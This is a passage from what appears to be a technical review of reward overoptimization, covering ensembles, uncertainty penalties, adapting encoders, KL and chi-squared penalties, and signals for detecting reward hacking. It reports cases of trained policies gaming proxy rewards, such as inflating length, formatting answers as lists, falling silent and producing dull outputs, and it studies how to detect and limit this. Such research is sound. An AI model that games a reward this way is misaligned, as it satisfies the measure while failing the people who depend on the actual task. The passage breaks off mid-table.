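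But the policy was far from maximizing its reward. Supervised training on the same data reached a similarity of 0.828, higher than the policy's own score, and a BLEU of 0.601. A judge model preferred the supervised translations by 59.2 to 33.5 percent, although it preferred the policy's headlines. The policy also better preserved the model's ability to answer questions in Chinese. The study shows that embedding similarity can usefully guide training, but it provides little evidence about what happens under stronger optimization.

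With BLEU and embedding similarity as rewards, similarity ended at 0.618 with the check for mixed languages and 0.231 without it. Policies trained without the check often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Their similarity fell far below its starting level of 0.559, which looks more like a breakdown of training than overoptimization, because a policy that was successfully gaming the encoder would have raised its similarity. The similarity threshold, below which the policy gets no signal, may have contributed.

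### Warning signs inside the models

A policy's own reward can help detect overoptimization. Fu and colleagues converted reward-model scores into predicted win rates and compared them with a judge's decisions. The two agreed up to a predicted win rate of about 80 percent, but the predictions were unreliable above that. This check is easy to run, though the cutoff may differ for another reward model.

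InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and others introduced in 2024, learns a compressed representation meant to keep only what helps predict preferences. Overoptimized answers tended to be outliers in the space of these representations. Miao, Ding and colleagues built on this finding with their Mahalanobis penalty.

An outlier test suits rewards that lead a policy away from familiar data. But a density reward favors outputs at the center of the reference set, which an outlier test would rate as the safest. A monitor for density rewards should therefore also flag unusually small distances, as a typicality test does.

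Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, propose a signal of reward hacking that comes from the policy itself. Energy loss is roughly how much the total size of the activations shrinks in the policy's last layer. It rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and an excessive rise accompanies reward hacking. Since some increase is normal, a developer has to decide how much is too much. Miao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, higher energy loss lowers an upper bound on an answer's relevance to its prompt. Actual relevance may be well below that bound, so it need not fall when the bound does. They also add energy loss to the reward as a penalty, which reduced reward hacking in their experiments. However, once a policy is trained to keep energy loss low, a low value is weaker evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking.

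Simple counts of the text can reveal problems that a score doesn't show. Raychev and colleagues examined one policy's stories from the point when its gold rating was highest and found that 94 percent began with the same line.

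## Ensembles and caution: scoring with several encoders and penalizing unfamiliar outputs

One defense against gaming is to score every output with an ensemble of several encoders. Another is to keep a single scorer and lower its scores for unfamiliar outputs. Most tests of both defenses use learned reward models instead of density rewards, but the logic is similar.

### Combining several scores

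Suppose $k$ encoders give an output the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. Three common rules for combining them are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs. Some versions subtract the variance instead.

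The scores first need a common scale. E5 gives even unrelated texts much higher cosine similarities than MiniLM does, so the minimum of the raw similarities would nearly always come from MiniLM. One solution is to measure each encoder's score in standard deviations above its average for the reference policy's outputs. The invented scores below use this scale, with $\lambda=1$.

| Output | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement |
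|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dull | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fools only A | 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Fools all three | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The mean ranks the output that fools encoder A above the good one, because one large error outweighs two accurate low scores. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both rank the output that fools encoder A last. No rule catches the output that fools all three encoders, and every rule scores the dull output above the good one. Adding encoders would not fix the dull output's ranking, because the encoders already represent it correctly.

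The cautious rules can also reject good outputs. If the reward is the minimum score across encoders, one encoder's mistakenly low score is enough to give a good output a low reward. With a variance penalty, raising one encoder's score lowers the total once that score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, so a good output can lose reward because one encoder correctly scores it much higher than the others do.

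All three rules assume that the encoders make different errors. Suppose each of three encoders produces too high a score for one output in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three do so for one output in a billion. If a tenth of each encoder's errors are common to all three, all three do so for about one in 10,000, and adding more encoders with the same common errors doesn't reduce that number.

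Adversarial hubs transferred mainly between related encoders, so an ensemble should combine encoders with different designs and training data. Even very different encoders can share errors, however, because three embeddings of 1,024 numbers each still miss nearly all the small pixel changes that one embedding misses. An ensemble can therefore make adversarial images harder to find but can't rule them out.

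### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

In October 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported large benefits from ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the 2022 design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, treating a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. Each ensemble had five much smaller proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

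The first experiments used the proxies to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30 percent over the average single proxy, and by about 75 percent when the labels were noisy. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but scoring them by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

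Under reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the true score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which hurt performance significantly. Four proxies usually worked about as well as five, but three were noticeably worse.

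Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores rose to roughly 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding answers that only some of the proxies overrated, like the third output in the table.

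Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether the errors differ. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, with a different random seed and sample of text each time. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences.

The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they ranked different outputs first more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one model increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models from the same pretraining run had more errors in common, so each tended to overrate the outputs that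 the others ranked first.

Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better for this reason. In best-of-$n$ sampling of summaries, outputs chosen using a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time on average. The figure was 87.3 percent using the mean score of five models with the same pretraining, and 90 percent using the mean score of five with different pretraining. The combination rule made little difference in these experiments, though the minimum was generally worse than the others.

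Under reinforcement learning with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, quality still fell in many runs, as measured by a larger reward model. With separately pretrained members, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with a judge model that had not seen that data showed more reward hacking, so the first measurement was probably too optimistic. A held-out encoder could also overstate quality if its training data resembled that of the rewarded encoders.

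Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. An assistant trained for helpfulness came to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Policies trained on three of the ensemble's five members did the same. Summaries from models trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors.

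The members agreed about these outputs because they extrapolated from the preference data in the same way. For instance, human raters slightly preferred longer summaries. Every member could learn this preference, and nothing in the data showed at what length it should stop. Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but it can be small for outputs far from all the examples.

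The difference in design may help explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They used a reward model trained on human preferences as the ground truth. If that model rewarded length or formulaic answers, the experiment counted those features as quality, so it could not reveal errors that the model shared with the proxies.

### Later work on shared errors

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests an ensemble that needs less, with three scoring layers on top of one network. A policy trained against it with reinforcement learning reached a true score similar to that of a policy trained against three separate networks. The three layers can offset one another's errors, but not those of the network they share. Several density estimates computed from one encoder have the same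 limitation.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when averaging works. It assumes that the policy exactly maximizes the reward minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the KL divergence, and that the ensemble's $n$ reward models are drawn independently from the same training process. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average over all possible reward models. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of models should roughly halve the effect of independent errors. If the average over all possible models is biased, the policy trained on the ensemble converges to one that exploits the bias.

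The proof relies on an inequality that links differences in reward to differences in the resulting policies' quality. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant in this inequality can be as large as

$$\frac{e^{2/\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ this is about 5 billion, so the proof guarantees almost nothing for an ensemble of practical size with a weak KL penalty. The guarantee is for the worst case, and real ensembles may do far better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run ensemble experiments, so their result explains the pattern Eisenstein and colleagues found but adds no new evidence for it.

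### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Some methods measure unfamiliarity directly, because the members of an ensemble can agree on outputs far from their training data. Yu, Wu and Block proposed such a method for best-of-$n$ sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026). It applies pessimism, which means scoring an uncertain option near the low end of its plausible range.

They first froze a reward model and took the features it computes after ten layers, $T(x,y)$. They then trained a second network, $P(x,y)$, to predict these features for ordinary responses that a language model had written to grade-school math problems. The second network should predict well for similar responses and badly for unusual ones, so the method subtracts its error from the learned reward $\hat r$:

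$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

Novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning often reward an agent for the same kind of error. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on new grade-school problems and on two harder sets of problems, without retraining the predictor. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers. "Peak" is the best accuracy for any number of samples, and "final" is the accuracy with 512.

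| Selection by | Grade-school math, peak / final | Harder math, peak / final | General reasoning, peak / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5% | 11.5 / 8.5% | 17.3 / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3% | 13.6 / 11.9% | 22.9 / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1% | 12.3 / 10.1% | 18.5 / 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline seen with large numbers of samples. On the two harder collections, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which had become misleading. On the reasoning problems, choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 cut accuracy to 1.7 percent.

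When the penalty made up 80 percent of the combined score, final accuracy on grade-school math was 81.0 percent with the reward model's features and 74.9 percent with features from a random network. A more accurate predictor was not necessarily better. One version cut the training error from about 0.24 to 0.13, but final accuracy fell from 82.2 to 80.2 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor can also become too good at reproducing the features of unfamiliar responses.

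Some of the penalty's benefit seems to come from format. Responses were supposed to give the final number on a line with a special marker, but many long responses that the reward model rated highly left this line out. The penalty favored concise responses that included it. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer and that the penalty helps filter out those in the wrong format.

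### The linear analysis and its limits

Yu and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which embeddings follow a Gaussian centered at zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on a few familiar directions. The learned reward is correct in those directions, but it also responds to the remaining ones, which have nothing to do with quality. Let $a$ be the standard deviation of the true reward among samples and $b$ that of the error. If the two are uncorrelated, best-of-$N$ sampling with the learned reward has an expected true reward of

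$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\,M_N,\qquad M_N\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. Perfect selection would earn $aM_N$. With $a=b$, selection by the learned reward therefore earns 71 percent of the possible gain. As with the independent noise discussed earlier, the true reward keeps rising with $N$, so the model doesn't reproduce the decline that the method is meant to prevent.

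In this setting, a suitable predictor's error approximates how far an embedding extends in the unfamiliar directions. If the penalty on this distance is strong enough, the loss relative to perfect selection stays below a constant, however large $N$ becomes. The possible gain grows without limit as $N$ increases, so the fraction lost approaches zero.

"Eventually" can mean after more samples than anyone could draw. Suppose there are 750 unfamiliar directions with variance 1, and $a=b=1$. Samples then extend about 27.4 units in those directions combined, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so the penalty subtracts almost the same amount from each one. The small differences mostly add noise to the ranking. With 512 samples and the weakest penalty that the proof allows, selection would achieve about 1.9, compared with 2.2 without the penalty and 3.0 for perfect selection.

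Real responses probably vary much more in how unfamiliar they are, which would make the penalty more useful. The main evidence for the method is therefore its experiments.

### Gaming the familiarity penalty

The prediction error estimates novelty in representation space, so subtracting it resembles adding a density reward. A policy could exploit this by writing familiar-looking outputs. On the math problems, a short solution in the requested format might receive almost no penalty even if its answer is wrong.

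Best-of-512 sampling leaves little room for such gaming because it chooses among responses that the starting model already writes and stays within about 5.2 nats of KL divergence from that model. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the penalized score. Training could make rare, familiar-looking errors common, or lead to very simple text whose features are easy to predict even though the predictor has never seen such text. The earlier image models failed in a similar way when they gave high likelihood to unfamiliar but simple photographs of house numbers.

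For a density reward, a familiarity penalty computed from the final embedding would mostly duplicate the reward. A penalty computed from earlier layers might be more useful, because those layers may retain information that the final embedding has lost. It could flag gibberish whose final embedding lies among those of good essays. It would not discourage dull outputs, which are familiar at every layer.

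*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes GARDO, a method for image generators that applies an extra penalty only to samples with uncertain rewards.

### Encoders that adapt during training

A frozen encoder has the same blind spots throughout training, so the model has time to learn to exploit them. A training run in *AdvFD* (Gao et al., August 2026) shows this more clearly than the paper's artificial noise pattern. Gao and colleagues trained an image generator by gradient descent to reduce the Fréchet distance under Inception alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance under Inception fell by 29.4 percent while the distance under CLIP rose by 8.5 percent.

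Their remedy keeps three frozen encoders in the loss and adds a fourth, which starts as a copy of Inception and changes during training. The generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance under all four encoders. After every two generator updates, the fourth encoder changes to increase the distance between real and generated images. If the generator begins to exploit something that the fourth encoder does not detect, the encoder can learn to detect it.

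The fourth encoder could also increase the Fréchet distance without detecting any new difference between the images, because multiplying all its features by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which transforms them so that the features of the real images have a mean of zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix.

The table shows results for a generator with 131 million parameters. The ratios are again relative to validation photographs, which score 1. The averages for the three frozen encoders are calculated from the published scores.

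| Training | FID | Ratio on the three frozen encoders | Ratio on three encoders outside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frozen encoders | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth, frozen encoder | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| With a fourth, adapting encoder | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |
| Adapting encoder without whitening | 10.69 | 76.5 | 40.54 |

The adapting encoder improved every measure. The longer run received as much computing time as the adapting version, so extra computation does not explain the gain. But both the longer run and the run with a fourth frozen encoder got much worse on the three frozen encoders in their own loss. This points to a problem with optimization, so neither run is a good example of gaming.

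For this generator, the adapting encoder lowered the ratios inside and outside the loss by about 30 percent each, which could reflect better training overall. With a larger generator of the same design, the ratio fell by about 20 percent on the frozen encoders and by 41 percent on those outside the loss, which is better evidence that the method reduced blind spots. The benefit was small for some other generators. For the largest model of a second design, the ratio outside the loss fell only from 2.69 to 2.50.

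The method needs extra computation during training but not during image generation, and it is sensitive to its settings. Without whitening, the fourth encoder's features grew by several orders of magnitude and image quality collapsed. Raising the fourth encoder's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the average ratio over all six encoders from 3.92 to 5.46, which removed nearly all of the improvement over the three frozen encoders.

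Gao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. An adapting encoder might help a policy where a frozen ensemble cannot, because it could learn to separate dull outputs from the more varied reference set. However, the same output could earn different rewards at different times, so a rising reward would no longer show that the policy was improving. The policy and encoder might also keep adapting to each other without converging. A designer would need a fixed test that neither the policy nor the encoder trains on.

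## KL penalties: keeping the policy near its starting point

A KL penalty limits gaming without any information about which outputs are bad. It penalizes the policy for output probabilities that differ from the reference policy's, on the assumption that the reference policy seldom produces outputs that the proxy reward scores wrongly. This assumption is reasonable for gibberish but fails for a dull answer that the reference policy already gives now and then.

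### How far a probability can grow

With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by an exponential of the reward:

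$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The argument holds only if $Z$ is finite, a condition that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states explicitly.

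Now suppose that all rewards lie within a range of width $R$. Since $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le e^{R/\beta}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, a range of $R=2$, so $\beta=0.1$ gives $R/\beta=20$. No output's probability can then grow by more than a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

An increase by a factor of at most $e^{20}$ is far too small to make most gibberish likely. For example, a string of 22 tokens, each with a one in ten thousand chance under the reference model, has a reference probability of about $e^{-200}$. The policy can raise this to at most about $e^{-180}$, or $10^{-78}$, so it would effectively never produce the string.

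A dull answer with a reference probability of 1 percent is another matter. If it gets the highest possible reward and everything else gets the lowest, its share becomes

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{20}}{0.01\,e^{20}+0.99}\approx 0.9999998$$

A much smaller lead also does damage, because the dull answer reaches a share of one half if it outscores the rest by 23 percent of the range.

With real encoders, the lead may be smaller still. By the earlier estimate for the text encoder E5, an output in the mean direction scores 0.14 higher than a typical one. At $\beta=0.1$, that would raise a dull answer's probability from 1 to 4 percent. At $\beta=0.03$, the probability would reach 52 percent, while that of the gibberish would remain negligible.

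The growth bound also applies to the total probability of any group of outputs. If one in a million reference outputs is repetitive filler, growth by a factor of 485 million is more than enough for filler to make up almost all of the policy's output, even though each particular text is extremely rare. The penalty therefore stops gaming that requires very improbable outputs. It does not stop gaming through patterns the reference policy already produces, such as padding, stock phrases, lists and repetition, unless $\beta$ is large compared with the reward gained from them.

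*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives every output a probability above zero if the reference policy does. This is true, but those probabilities can be very small. In the example, all the other answers together keep a probability of about two in ten million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that a weak penalty commonly specifies a target concentrated on few outputs, so even perfect training would lose variety. Reversing the order of the two policies in the divergence helps somewhat. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that the other answers would then keep at most 5 percent of the probability.

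### Silence within a small KL budget

Raising an outcome's probability from 1 percent to certainty requires a KL divergence of only $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show what a trained policy can do within a small KL limit. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy, and a sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1. The researchers imposed a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation, rather than a penalty.

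With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns, because after several silences Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction but could not stay silent reliably. A judge model preferred the reference policy's conversations 89 percent of the time against the 20-nat policy and 85 percent of the time against the 10-nat policy.

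The reward here was sentiment, not density, and there were only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. But this is direct evidence that a policy can be degenerate even under a fairly tight KL limit. It also shows why KL divergence per token is a misleading measure. In longer conversations, the same total budget comes to less per token on average, yet silence was at least as frequent.

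### Bounded and unbounded rewards

The growth bound is useful only when the range of the reward is small compared with $\beta$. Cosine similarity has a range of 2, and a kernel density rescaled to a maximum of 1 has a range of 1, but the logarithm of a density can have a much larger range.

In the earlier 768-dimensional Gaussian example, the center's log density is 384 nats above a typical sample's. If the policy starts with the reference set's distribution of embeddings, the reward is the log density, and $\beta=1$, then $\pi^*$ is a Gaussian with half the original variance. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) gives a more general formula for a reference policy with several Gaussian clusters and a reward that falls with squared distance from a target. Under this formula, every cluster shrinks and moves toward the target.

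This penalty would not even keep the policy from producing gibberish. Suppose the encoder places a gibberish string exactly at the center, and the string's reference probability is $e^{-200}$. If we measure density relative to its value at the center, the string has weight $e^{-200}$ in the formula for $\pi^*$, while all ordinary outputs together have weight $2^{-384}$, or about $e^{-266}$, so the string gets nearly all the probability. With $\beta=2$, the weight of ordinary outputs rises to $e^{-156}$ and the string becomes negligible again.

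Novelty rewards based on negative log density have no upper limit. In the same example, such a reward grows with half the squared distance from the center, and $Z$ is finite only if $\beta>1$. With a weaker penalty there is no best policy, because moving farther out always increases the penalized reward. Rescaling embeddings to length one limits the distance, but this doesn't always help. With a kernel bandwidth of 0.1, the negative log density can still vary by up to 200 nats.

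To make the policy's embeddings match the distribution of the reference set instead of concentrating near its peak, a designer could use the reward $\log p(z)-\log q(z)$, where $p$ is the density of the reference set and $q$ is the density of the reference policy's own outputs. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's embeddings follow $p$ exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes this kind of reward as a correction, positive where the reference policy produces too few outputs and negative where it produces too many. Both densities must be estimated accurately, because an error in either one changes the target distribution.

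### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail badly when rewards are unbounded. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution, such as a power law, is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

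Their first theorem says that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of rewards above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average. The KL cost is roughly

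$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL penalty falls toward zero as $t$ increases. The table gives values calculated with $c=10$ for a power law, $\Pr(U>t)=t^{-3}$, and an exponential distribution, $\Pr(U>t)=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Power law: gain / KL cost | Exponential: gain / KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
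| 1,000 | 1% | 15 / 0.15 | 10 / 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 / 0.0003 | 10 / 10.0 |

This result does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average true reward. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward barely changes. The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text.

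The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With the power law in the table, a reward above 1,000 appears once in a billion samples from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing during training.

They also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit. This happens because $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so the optimal policy selects for quality as if the error were absent. However, the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than they state. An error with an exponential tail counts as light-tailed, but it makes $Z$ infinite once $\beta$ is small enough, and then no optimal policy exists.

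Independence matters more in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but noisier for middling outputs than for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extreme scores then yields middling outputs. Density rewards probably violate independence too, since an encoder's largest errors may well occur on text unlike its training data.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, to find out which case applies in practice. Scores for random tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model also looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The researchers then used gradients to search for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have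 a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A better search might find higher scores, so the test does not rule out heavy tails.

Cosine similarity is bounded, so rewards based on it cannot be heavy-tailed and the theorem does not apply to them. Kwa and colleagues warn against bounding a reward when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks. This seems a minor concern for essays or translations.

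### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence is lenient toward rare outputs because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

The two earlier examples show the difference.

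| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dull answer from 1% to 50% | 1.6 | 24 |
| Gibberish from $e^{-200}$ to 1% | 1.9 | about $10^{83}$ |

A chi-squared penalty also restrains dull answers. If the objective is the average reward minus $\beta\chi^2$, the best policy multiplies the probability of an output by at most $1+R/(2\beta)$, which is 11 when $R/\beta=20$. In the earlier example, where the dull answer gets the highest reward and everything else the lowest, its share rises from 1 percent to 10.9 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent under the KL penalty. The same $\beta$ is not equally strict under the two penalties, and a designer could weaken the chi-squared penalty until the dull answer dominated, but the maximum growth would rise in proportion to $1/\beta$ rather than exponentially, as it does under the KL penalty.

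Laidlaw and colleagues use the square root of the divergence, which gives a guarantee. Let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's outputs, and let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the changes in average reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

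With $\rho=0.8$, the true reward is certain to rise if the proxy gain exceeds $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This guarantee holds however wrong the proxy is about particular outputs. But to use it, a designer must estimate $\rho$, which requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs. When the correlation is weak, there may also be no policy that exceeds the minimum proxy gain by a useful margin.

The researchers tested their method in five settings where training on the proxy alone did serious harm. For tasks with many steps, they penalized changes in the states the policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses at each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, slightly lower insulin doses can add up to dangerous glucose levels. The table shows the median true reward in that simulation and for a chatbot. In the simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin.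 For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training | Diabetes simulation (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions reached | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions reached | −47.6 | – |

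In the simulation, what the penalty measured mattered much more than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence remains. There, chi-squared did better by 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs. The best penalty weight for each method was also chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The chi-squared penalty worked with a wider range of weights, which may be its main practical advantage.

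### What a strong penalty costs

The growth bound limits good outputs as well as bad ones. If $R/\beta=20$ and the reference policy produces a brilliant solution with probability $e^{-40}$, the optimal policy under the penalty produces it with probability at most $e^{-20}$, or about once in 500 million attempts. *SAGE* (2026) makes this objection for mathematical reasoning, where a KL penalty leads training to neglect correct solutions that the reference policy rarely produces.

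Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four other projects that did well without it and two that did well with it. It also describes a comparison by the developers of Skywork-OR1 in which, with the penalty, the KL divergence fell quickly toward zero and accuracy on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

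These projects can drop the penalty partly because their rewards come from a program that checks answers. DAPO's developers chose such a reward to avoid reward hacking. A density reward has no comparable check, so these projects provide little evidence about whether training on one without a penalty would be safe.

Even with checked answers, the evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In *APO* (2025), a model that works with text and images improved faster at reasoning without the penalty, but its performance later declined, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. The penalized model kept improving steadily and did better on general benchmarks. The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on provoking harmful replies, a stronger penalty made the attack prompts more varied but less effective, and no weight made them both varied and effective.

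A KL penalty may offer little benefit over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an earlier finding that, at the same KL divergence, explicit penalties yield more proxy reward but no more true reward.

One compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate training and updates shrink, but resets also weaken the protection. If training converged between resets, $k$ rounds could multiply an output's probability under the original model by up to $e^{kR/\beta}$, the same as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. With $R/\beta=20$, ten rounds would be enough for the gibberish at $e^{-200}$ to become common. Real training rarely converges between resets, so the protection probably weakens more slowly, but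 a developer who resets the reference should still measure the KL divergence from the original model.

### Penalizing only uncertain samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty to only about 10 percent of the images in each batch. It trains image generators by reinforcement learning on one proxy reward and uses two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward, to choose which images to penalize. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image outscores under the proxy, then subtracts the average share it outscores under the other two models. A large difference suggests that the proxy is overrating the image, so the penalty applies to the images with the largest differences.

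GARDO also resets the reference policy, either when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. To encourage variety, it multiplies an image's advantage by the cosine distance between its DINOv3 embedding and that of the nearest other image in the group, but only if the image scores above the group's average.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the requested objects, colors and positions. HPSv3 is a learned model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

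| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
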